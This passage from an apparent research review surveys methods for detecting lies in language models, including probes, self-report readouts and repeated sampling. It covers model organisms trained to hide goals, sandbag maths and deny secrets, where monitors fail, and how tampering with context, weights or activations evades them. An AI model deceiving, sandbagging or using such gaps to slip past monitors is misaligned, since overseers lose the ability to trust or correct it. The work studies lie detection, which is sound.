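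Another possible explanation is that residual rank reacted to the trigger word. As the paper describes the prompts, only the lying condition contained it. A measure that reacted only to the trigger would also separate the lies from both other groups and give those two groups similar values, as residual rank did. Testing the naive liar with the trigger in its prompt would help to settle this. The naive liar may also have had some knowledge of the facts, since GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of web text before either copy learned its answers.

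The smallest GPT-2 has 117 million parameters, and 20 simple facts are a small sample. *Rift* also tested three newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, not specially trained to lie. When told to give wrong answers as part of a story, all three had a higher residual rank for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact tested (18, 40 and 34 facts). Residual rank also perfectly separated lies from honest answers when Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini invented their own lies to win a bluffing game. But in the smallest of the three models, honest errors also had a higher residual rank than correct answers, so the measure partly reflected uncertainty.

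The newer models lied under one prompt and told the truth under another, so a probe may detect the difference between the prompts instead of the lying. The same weakness made several lie probes look better than they were in the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues. *Rift* controlled for prompt length by padding the honest prompts with neutral filler, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B the lies still ranked higher on all 20 facts. But filler does not make an ordinary question resemble a request for fiction. The padding also reduced the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 from 0.96 to nearly zero. *Rift* is therefore more valuable for its control than for its near-perfect scores, which may not carry over to models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

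*Can LLMs Lie?* offers stronger evidence that a model still holds the correct answer when it lies. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle and late layers favoured candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne before the answer began. They then looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose removal most reduced lying. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate of ordinary errors. In another example, a model told to lie about Jeff Bezos described him as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads off it correctly named him as the founder of Amazon. Switching off heads could not have produced the correct answer if the model had not stored it. But the experiment does not show that an uncertainty readout would differ between a model that is lying and one that lacks the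 answer.

### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Most of this internal evidence comes from instructed lies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told because a scenario gave it an incentive. For each setting, Luikham calculated a direction in the hidden states that separated deceptive from honest responses. The cosine between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, while about 0.01 would be expected by chance. The two kinds of deception therefore seem to share part of their representation.

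Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. In a task that required distinguishing fabrications, omissions and honest answers, the probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of omissions. A monitor tested only on instructed lies may therefore look more reliable than it would be in use.

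The timing of the measurement also matters. At the last token before the response, a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604, even when trained on spontaneous examples. A monitor that reads its probe at that point, as some confidence probes do, would miss most of the signal. These figures are provisional because the study covers a single model and a language model labelled the spontaneous lies.

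### Whether repeated samples reveal a lie

The consistent liar in the bridge example gave the same false year every time, so its semantic entropy was zero. It is largely unknown whether real models lie this consistently, because there seems to be no published experiment that repeatedly samples answers known to be lies and compares their semantic entropy with that of honest answers. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that the result depends on how many lies the model can choose from.

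When a model has only two options, it probably tells the same lie almost every time it is sampled. Von Klinski and colleagues told three models to give the factually incorrect answer to yes-or-no questions, and the false option received more than 99 percent of the two options' combined probability. If each sample chose between them at that rate, ten samples would all contain the same lie at least 90 percent of the time.

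An open question allows many lies. Llama's layers favoured both Sydney and Melbourne before it answered, so different samples might well name different cities. If a model told to lie about the bridge spread its answers evenly over five wrong years, its semantic entropy would be 1.61, compared with 0.90 for the honest but unsure model. Sampling could then flag the lie, but the lie would look like a guess. High verbalized confidence alongside the scattered answers would not show that the model was lying, because confabulating models can show that combination too.

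Follow-up questions give some evidence of whether models keep to a lie. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) instructed models to deceive and followed each deceptive answer with another question. When models deceived again, they kept to the same lie in 59 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model and on where the instruction appeared. But some models often stopped deceiving. GPT-4o and o1 kept to the same lie after 64 to 71 percent of all their first deceptive answers, o1-preview after 28 percent and Gemini after 4 percent. Unlike resampling, a follow-up question lets the model see its earlier answer, so it may try to stay consistent with it.

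Sampling also reveals little about honest errors that a model repeats. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an average entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, from five samples each. Both values are close to zero, and the difference is small compared with the variation within each group.

Changing the question may reveal more than repeating it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a strategic inconsistency, in which a model answers correctly in one context and falsely in another where the falsehood serves a goal. A model that is mistaken should be wrong in both. The paper's method is to ask each question in a direct and a logically reversed form, to cancel out any general preference for one reply, and to analyse the distribution of responses. For the bridge, a monitor could ask for the year once with an incentive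 to say 1913 and once without. If the model answers 1913 every time with the incentive and 1931 every time without it, entropy is zero in both cases, and only the change in the answer suggests a lie.

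## Falsehoods and hidden goals put in by training

Apart from the false answers of the backdoored models, which came with high stated belief, the lies discussed so far came mostly from prompts that asked for or rewarded them. Someone could instead train a model to say that the Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1913, and the prompt would then contain no sign of the falsehood. Researchers study such cases with model organisms, which are models trained to show a known bad behaviour, to test detectors. When a detector misses a trained falsehood, either the detector has failed or the model was not lying, and researchers often can't tell which from the model's answers.

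### Three outcomes of the same training

After such training, the model might still know that the bridge opened in 1931 but answer "1913". It might now believe that the bridge opened in 1913. Or it might have learned to produce "1913" as a conditioned response, without representing the answer as true or false. In all three cases the model gives the same answer, probably with a high token probability.

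Only the model that knows the truth and denies it should show a conflict between its readouts. It represents the year as 1931 while writing 1913, so a truth probe can give the answer a low value while token probability stays high. In a model that believes 1913, every readout should favour 1913, as with any honest error. A conditioned response involves no judgement about the year that the output could conflict with. If the model has 1931 stored, a follow-up question might still bring it up and so lower P(True), but the original answer would not have been a lie.

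Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training can change which claims a truth probe classifies as true. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as fact, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One such claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). After this training, a truth probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained models also mostly maintained the claim when told that their training had included something false. A system prompt asserting the claim had a similar effect on the probe, but models prompted this way often gave up the claim when challenged, so a truth probe's agreement with an answer is weak evidence that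 the model firmly believes it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, using a smaller Llama model. These caught most of the falsehoods on topics absent from their training data, but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended. A wrong opening date for an obscure bridge is closer in plausibility to those than to a false law of gravity, so a probe might well classify it as true. Even when a probe caught a falsehood, it may have responded to a trace of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

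Conditioned responses are harder to identify. Smith and colleagues argue that distinguishing them from strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that evidence from current models may not be enough to settle those claims.

### Checking what a model organism believes

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to build model organisms that clearly know the truth when they lie. They first surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that these held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, other researchers had trained a model to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. This model assumed a male user 23 percent of the time when a question depended on gender without asking about it. Another set of models was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the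 models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

Asking the organisms about themselves would not have been conclusive, because Llama 3.3 70B, the model most of them were built on, sometimes falsely reported having hidden behaviours. When it was asked about four behaviours it had never been trained to show, it claimed to have each one in 17.5 to 20 percent of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 percent.

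Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms from those two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each organism had one of seven hidden behaviours, such as getting English maths questions wrong on purpose, and denied it when asked. To create the training data, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and replies, and had a second model tidy these up. They then trained the organism on this data without the prompt. For the tests, they kept only denials whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. For example, one organism reasoned "I do know the user is female" before telling the user it had no information about their gender.

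An organism could have learned to write such reasoning without believing it, so the researchers also looked for effects of the belief on new tasks. Translating "I was very pleased" into French, for instance, requires a masculine or feminine adjective. The gender organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on their belief in 60 percent of such tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78 percent. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions. This is better evidence of belief than earlier organisms had. But proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test contains only lies that at least one method can already detect.

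### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the transcript, including the reasoning, and rates how likely the model is to be lying.
- The Apollo probe follows a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It learns to distinguish activations under an instruction to be honest from activations under an instruction to deceive.
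- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the yes-or-no answer.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie. It looks for a pattern in the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no".

They first tested the detectors on prompted lies about trivia, using 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. They then tested them on the organisms, and the table gives median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

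| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1 percent of replies to ordinary instructions. With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still scored a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four, but its threshold no longer separated the two groups.

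A threshold problem had also inflated an earlier result for this probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scored each reply by the average across its tokens. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent.

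The reasoning judge did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But that test favoured the judge, which reads the model's reasoning, because every lie had passed a filter that required the reasoning to reveal the belief. On prompted lies by two models that do not write out their reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B, while the two probes scored between 0.74 and 0.84.

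To test whether training had caused the probes' lower scores, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. The Apollo probe, which uses activations, scored 0.50, and the unrelated-questions classifier, which uses token probabilities, scored 0.51. Both therefore fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt, even though they use different signals. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained version.

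### Probes trained on a wider range of falsehoods

Four months later, *Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better detection on some of the same organisms. Its training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of them contain a knowing falsehood. Nearly all of these falsehoods contradict either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, so their labels don't depend on which model is under study. Most of the transcripts consist of an existing dialogue with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply "Yes" or "No". Each reply is honest in some transcripts and false in others, so a probe can't learn to flag the word itself.

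The researchers trained four kinds of probe on this set. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers at every token of the last user and assistant turns. For the organisms, it has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 for a linear probe on one layer. On a test in which agents secretly carried out a forbidden side task, the best FIBS probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best monitor that read only the agents' actions had 0.977.

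The agents in that test had instructions to misbehave, so the hidden-goal test is more relevant here. It uses Cooney and colleagues' seven organisms based on Qwen 3.6 and an eighth that FAR.AI trained to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional seller of computing power. Each organism answers questions about its own goal, which it falsely denies having, and about the other organisms' goals, which it truthfully denies having. The researchers removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and ran the probe once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". The probe's score is the difference between its two outputs. The axial probe's median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.91.

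### Reading activations or asking the model

The same experiment compares the probes with a readout that needs no activations and no training. The self-report logit is the model's log-odds of admitting that it was untruthful:

self-report logit = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

where both probabilities are for the next reply after "Did you respond truthfully?". It is close to P(True) with the sign reversed. A model that gives "No" a probability of 0.1 and "Yes" 0.9 has a logit of −2.2. It will probably still claim to have been truthful, but it ranks as more suspicious than a model that gives "No" only 0.002, whose logit is −6.2.

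The table compares this readout with the axial probe. The last two columns give the share of lies each caught at a false positive rate of at most 2 percent.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, self-report | AUROC, probe | Caught, self-report | Caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 35% | 50% |
| Overpraises work by Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 7% | 42% |
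| Invents citations | 0.86 | 0.91 | 28% | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.91 | 0.90 | 43% | 17% |
| Gets English maths questions wrong | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6% | 5% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.97 | 0.81 | 74% | 48% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.96 | 0.83 | 61% | 25% |
| Steers customers to Bird Labs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 89% | 94% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 39% | 40% |

The medians are almost equal, but the two readouts often detect different lies. For the organism that assumes a female user, the self-report logit detected 460 of 621 lies and the probe detected 299, so the probe missed at least 161 lies that the logit detected. For the organism that overpraises, the probe detected 129 of 306 lies and the logit detected 21, so the logit missed at least 108 that the probe detected. Both readouts missed nearly all the lies about maths.

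A monitor could not easily use these differences by subtracting one readout from the other. The gender lies stood out more on the self-report logit, while the overpraising organism's lies stood out more on the probe, so the difference would probably point in opposite directions for different hidden goals. Someone looking for an unknown goal would not know which direction to test. The study doesn't report how closely the two scores agree on individual answers, so we don't know how well a disagreement score would detect lies.

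A third readout in the same study shows that detectors using the same kind of signal can fail on different cases. This readout, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It had the highest median AUROC, 0.94. It caught 92 and 88 percent of the two gender organisms' lies but only 13 percent of the overpraising organism's. Its successes and failures resemble the self-report logit's more than the probe's, although it reads activations as the probe does. This is probably because the oracle and the logit both rely on a Qwen model's judgement of whether a reply was truthful.

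The probes did better than the logit on falsehoods that seem to come from developers' training. The researchers asked models made in China about politically sensitive topics, and another model judged which answers were false. For models with at least 9 billion parameters, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98. The self-report logit scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models, including the smallest, and 1.00 on the much larger Kimi K3. However, the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences in topic may have raised the scores. The researchers also did not check what the models believed about each question.

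Results from a competition also favour asking the model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia's Quest, in which entrants tried to detect lies by fine-tuned or prompted models. The winner among entries with access to the models' internals used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript. The paper's own detector, which combined two fixed directions in the activations, would have placed 16th of 30.

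### Why the two studies differ

FAR.AI's researchers also compared their probe's results with Cooney and colleagues' on lies about the seven hidden behaviours that both studies tested. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The two studies compared the lies with different kinds of honest answers. FAR.AI used the organisms' denials of goals they did not have, and Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions, such as whether a model knew the user's age. The probes also differed in design, training data and the text they were applied to.

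The design seems to explain a good part of the gap. When the researchers instead trained linear probes on single layers with the same FIBS data, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. But using several layers and asking a question may capture most of the benefit without a network with millions of parameters. On the hidden-goal test with the follow-up question, the simple average of linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as the axial probe's 0.91.

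Training data probably explains some of the rest. The Did-You-Lie probe learned from answers about which country a city is in, a much narrower set than FIBS. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, including this one, and name the composition of the training data as the biggest difference between them. In FAR.AI's test of agents with secret tasks, the probes kept improving as the number of transcripts rose from 3,000 to 153,000. With at least 15,000 transcripts, spreading them over more families changed the AUROC by at most 0.015. The amount of data therefore seems to matter more than its variety, though this test did not involve lies put in by training.

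The axial probe may also have benefited from the text it was given. In the comparison with the Did-You-Lie probe, its transcripts still contained the reasoning, and the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal. The reasoning judge had the same advantage. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question, the axial probe's average AUROC for the two gender organisms fell from 0.95 to 0.82, about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.83. For the animal welfare, overpraising, citation and self-promotion organisms, it stayed at about 0.92, well above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.74. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different honest answers, but the advantage of FAR.AI's probe still looks solid for those four behaviours and doubtful for the gender secrets. On maths, it did slightly worse than the Did-You-Lie probe.

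The studies also emphasise different measures. In the median case, the axial probe caught 40 percent of lies at a 2 percent false positive rate, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. That is only slightly above the 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues reported for the Did-You-Lie probe, and FAR.AI's threshold was easier to get right because it was based on each organism's own honest answers. The newer probes are much better at ranking lies above honest answers, but at a strict threshold they still miss most lies.

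FAR.AI's researchers suggest that their probe missed the maths lies because the model did not believe, when asked, that it had the hidden goal. The maths organism tends to reason "I am trained to" underperform, while the gender organisms reason that they "know" the user's gender. When the researchers put an example of the maths organism's deliberately wrong answers before the question, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They think the example activated the belief. However, the example also put evidence of the behaviour into the transcript, which made the denial the kind of falsehood that FIBS trains probes to detect. The model may still have lacked the belief without the example, but a detector's failure can't be the main evidence for that, because then no failure would ever count against the detector.

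### Whether the signal is in the model or the text

In the hidden-goal test, an organism lies about its own goal and honestly denies having other goals, so a probe might detect the topic rather than the lie. The Bird Labs organism was built to check this. It has its hidden goal only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. With free-tier users, it behaves like the original model, so its denial is true. The axial probe separated its denials of the Bird Labs goal from its denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94 percent of the Bird Labs denials made to business customers and 2 percent of those made to free users.

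The model and the goal asked about were the same in both conditions, so the topic can't explain most of the difference. The topic may explain part of the separation that remained for free users, and so may a trace of the hidden goal. The result also shows that someone who questioned this model only as a free user would get honest denials and learn nothing about how it treats businesses.

As another control, Al Zami and colleagues fed the fine-tuned model's transcripts to the original model. If the original model's activations also separate lies from honest answers, the clue must be in the text. They calculated a "knowledge direction" by comparing activations on questions the model could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial of knowledge. For a Llama organism that hid its knowledge of the user's gender, this direction had an AUROC of 0.861 in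 the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the original. The signal therefore came mostly from the fine-tuned model's internal state.

That success was narrow, because 2.5 percent of random directions scored above 0.824 on the same data. In a Mistral organism with the same secret, the knowledge direction scored 0.440, worse than guessing. Directions based on the model playing honest and deceptive characters did not help detect the Llama organism's lies. On other data, those directions had responded mainly to the wording of a denial, and here both the lies and the honest answers were denials.

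### Specialised and general probes

A probe may also fail because it learned to detect a different kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training linear probes for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and concealment. Each probe learned to distinguish the model's activations under an honest instruction from those under an instruction to deceive in one way. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts the model stated explained only 2.5 percent.

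On ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, a general-purpose probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and using the best specialised probe for each set gave 0.797. The last figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe on half of a set and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance, so the advantage is partly real.

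However, some of the signals for the 16 kinds overlap. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85, so these probes would tend to miss the same lies. The counterfeiting probe's scores differed from the rest. When the researchers generated new examples of each kind, the matching probe ranked among the top three for only 8 of the 16 kinds.

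Cooney and colleagues tried to remedy this by training the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions. Its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others. *Telling FIBS* makes a better case for a general probe, since one training set and one design gave an AUROC above 0.9 for five of the eight organisms. But each organism needed a separate probe trained on that organism's activations, and the share of lies caught ranged from 5 to 94 percent.

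Specialised probes make sense for a developer worried about a known kind of deception, such as a model concealing what it can do. They are less useful against a hidden goal, because choosing the right probe requires some idea of what the model is hiding.

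## Tampering with the context, the input or the weights

An outsider can also interfere with a model that has no hidden goal. Someone who wants users to believe that the Tarnwick Bridge opened in 1913 could forge a document, alter the question, change the model's activations as it runs, retrain it, or rewrite the confidence it states. The model may then give a wrong answer without lying, so a probe may not find a correct answer that the model is hiding. Comparing readouts can expose the interference only if it affects some readouts more than others.

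### What each kind of tampering can reach

The table below is based on reasoning, not measurements, and on the assumption that the tampering stays in place while the monitor takes every readout. "Context" means the documents and earlier messages the model uses, and "input" means the question itself, including any image that comes with it.

| Point of interference | Example | Readouts it can reach | Disagreement to expect |
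|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A forged history of the bridge among the model's documents | All | None if the model accepts the forgery; a low truth probe or P(True) beside a high token probability if it still represents 1931 |
| Input | A slightly altered question or image | All, perhaps by different amounts | Hard to predict, because it depends on which readouts respond most |
| Activations | Numbers added to the hidden states at one layer | Everything the model computes from that layer onwards | Probes on earlier layers at first disagree with later layers and with the output |
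| Weights | Training on false documents about the bridge | All, in every conversation | None if the model comes to believe 1913; the same as for context if it still represents 1931 |
| Stated report alone | Software that changes "40 percent" to "95 percent" in the reply | Verbalized confidence | High verbalized confidence beside unchanged values for the rest |

By this reasoning, tampering that acts late should be the easiest to detect, because a forged document can affect everything the model computes afterwards, while a change to the stated number doesn't affect the other readouts. Even then, the gap between the stated number and the other readouts has to be unusual for the change to stand out. The honest but unsure model in the bridge example had a token probability of 0.55 and stated a confidence of 0.85, so changing 0.85 to 0.95 would only slightly widen the existing gap. A monitor with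 a copy of the original output could find the change by comparing the two texts, without using any readout.

A monitor can also take some readouts under conditions the tampering cannot affect. If it queries the model about the bridge again without the documents, a forged history cannot influence the second answer. A change from 1913 to 1931 would show that the documents influenced the first answer, but not that they were forged, since a genuine document can also correct a model's mistaken memory.

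Earlier results on tampering with weights fit both outcomes in the table. Slocum and colleagues' training on false documents usually made truth probes classify the false claim as true, and the backdoored models often gave false answers with high stated belief. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, in contrast, acted on beliefs that they denied. Harmless retraining, such as Cacioli's, also replaces the honest baseline, so a monitor that still uses the old baseline could flag the retraining as tampering.

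### Wrong values in earlier steps

The most detailed test of tampering with the context used arithmetic. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 problems that take two to four steps. They then replaced the model's answer to one step with a wrong value and carried the error through any later steps already in the transcript. For example, if the first step should give 12, the altered transcript might give 13, and the model would have to continue from there. They used five types of error: adding one, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and confusing a percentage with its complement. Including the unaltered versions, there were 1,400 transcripts.

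The researchers trained linear probes to tell altered transcripts from clean ones. They also computed six signals from the token probabilities of the model's output, such as entropy and average log-probability. They tested four small models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes five variants. All values in the table are AUROCs.

| Model | Probe, detecting the wrong value | Best output signal, detecting the wrong value | Probe, predicting that the error spoils the final answer |
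|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The models' wording was even less informative. None of the four variants without extended reasoning hedged in any of its 258 transcripts. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave one of the two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at either extreme. The paper gives no rates for either finding about confidence scores, and it does not measure whether repeated samples agreed.

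The probe reacted strongly while the output barely changed, which resembles the disagreement that the argument for comparing readouts predicts. But the probe had learned from examples of this kind of corruption, so a monitor that relied on it would need such examples as well as an honest baseline. The probe did generalise somewhat. When the researchers left one type of error out of the training data, the AUROC on that type was still at least 0.916. However, all five types were wrong values in arithmetic steps, so the result is little evidence of whether the probe would detect a forged history of a bridge.

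Much of the signal may also come from the text itself. A probe on the average of the token embeddings, which are the model's representations of tokens before any layer has processed them, reached an AUROC of about 0.91. The digits, units and lengths of the altered values must therefore have made many of them detectable. A probe on the last token's embedding scored 0.50 and improved sharply after one layer, so the model does carry the information forward, but this doesn't show that it recognises the value as wrong.

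Comparing the readouts would add little here, because the probe is nearly perfect alone and subtracting an output signal with an AUROC near 0.6 would mostly add noise.

#### Why the probe did not predict wrong answers

The probe's failure to predict wrong answers follows largely from what it had learned. Goel and colleagues tested this prediction only on altered transcripts, all of which contained a wrong value. The probe's score exceeded its alarm threshold in 96 to 100 percent of them. If a detector correctly gives all these transcripts high scores, the scores can do little to separate those that end in wrong answers from the rest. Whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the model does next. It may use the wrong value, recalculate it or make an unrelated mistake.

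The models also solved only 23 to 31 percent of the clean problems without extended reasoning, and the planted errors lowered this by a few points. The researchers counted a failure only if the model solved the clean version and got the altered one wrong, so fewer than a third of the problems could produce a failure. By the paper's formula, the comparison group includes problems that the model got wrong in both versions. An AUROC near 0.5 on this test therefore doesn't rule out better results from a probe trained to predict failure, especially in a more capable model.

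Another experiment also suggests that the wrong value often did not cause the wrong answer. The researchers had three models redo the altered step and continue from the new value. The probe then flagged fewer transcripts, between 32 and 39 percent, but accuracy did not improve. The probe's failure to predict wrong answers matters less to someone looking for tampering, because they want to find the altered step. But the probe would probably also flag a model's own arithmetic slip, which looks the same in the transcript.

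### Whether a model notices changes to its activations

Tampering with activations can leave no trace in the prompt, so a monitor might ask the model whether it notices anything. Anthropic tested this in 2025, and Lindsey (2026) describes the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To represent a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the model's activations while asking, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The prompt had explained that such injections were possible. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept before writing the word for any other reason.

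Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials with no injection. Injecting the same concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

The result depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered "yes" in 20 percent of trials without an injection and 42 percent with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection showed any sign that the model had noticed the concept. A monitor based on this vaguer question would raise far too many false alarms.

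#### Replications

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares Gemma 3 27B before and after its training as an assistant. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so the model had to rely on traces from earlier in the conversation. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injections.

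| Study | Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, including naming the concept | 0 of 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 4 to 54%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4 to 32%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, assistant, weaker injection | 11% | 0% |
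| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, base model | 40 to 42% | 42% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Same model, given a document on how introspection might work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Rivera and Africa | Best of the seven trained models | 95.5% | 0% |

The base model's respectable hit rate is not evidence of detection, because the model reported injections just as often when there were none. The false alarm rates of zero are also uncertain. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and none in 30 trials with a rate of up to about 10 percent. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which extends the experiment to models that also take images, reports a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent over 972 trials. If someone had tampered with one conversation in 1,000, a monitor with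 that false alarm rate and Opus 4.1's hit rate would raise about 15 false alarms for every correct one.

#### What the model detects

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias explained the whole effect, since injections raised the odds of "yes" equally for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?". In larger models, the bias explains only part of the effect. At one setting that worked well for detection, Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model also reported feeling that it had hands in 29 percent of trials, but it reported injections more often.

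Even a model that detects an injection often can't identify the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 percent of the time. Models also can't reliably identify where the interference took place. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions asked them to distinguish the two. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained similar results when they falsely told their model that someone might have changed its weights. A model's report might therefore alert a monitor to tampering, but it would not show which row of the table applied, and it might also flag a strange but innocent prompt.

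Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a clear disagreement between readouts. By default, their model almost always denied the injection. But when they applied the model's output step to layers shortly before the last, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent, then fell in the final two or three layers. A monitor that read the earlier layers could have detected an injection that the model's answer denied. The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt and the model. The document that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing.

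Models may make such denials partly because assistants learn to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suppressed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, and the model's hit rate rose from 11 to 64 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7 percent. However, noticing an injection does not protect a model from its effects. Rivera and Africa's trained models were easier to steer with injections than the original models.

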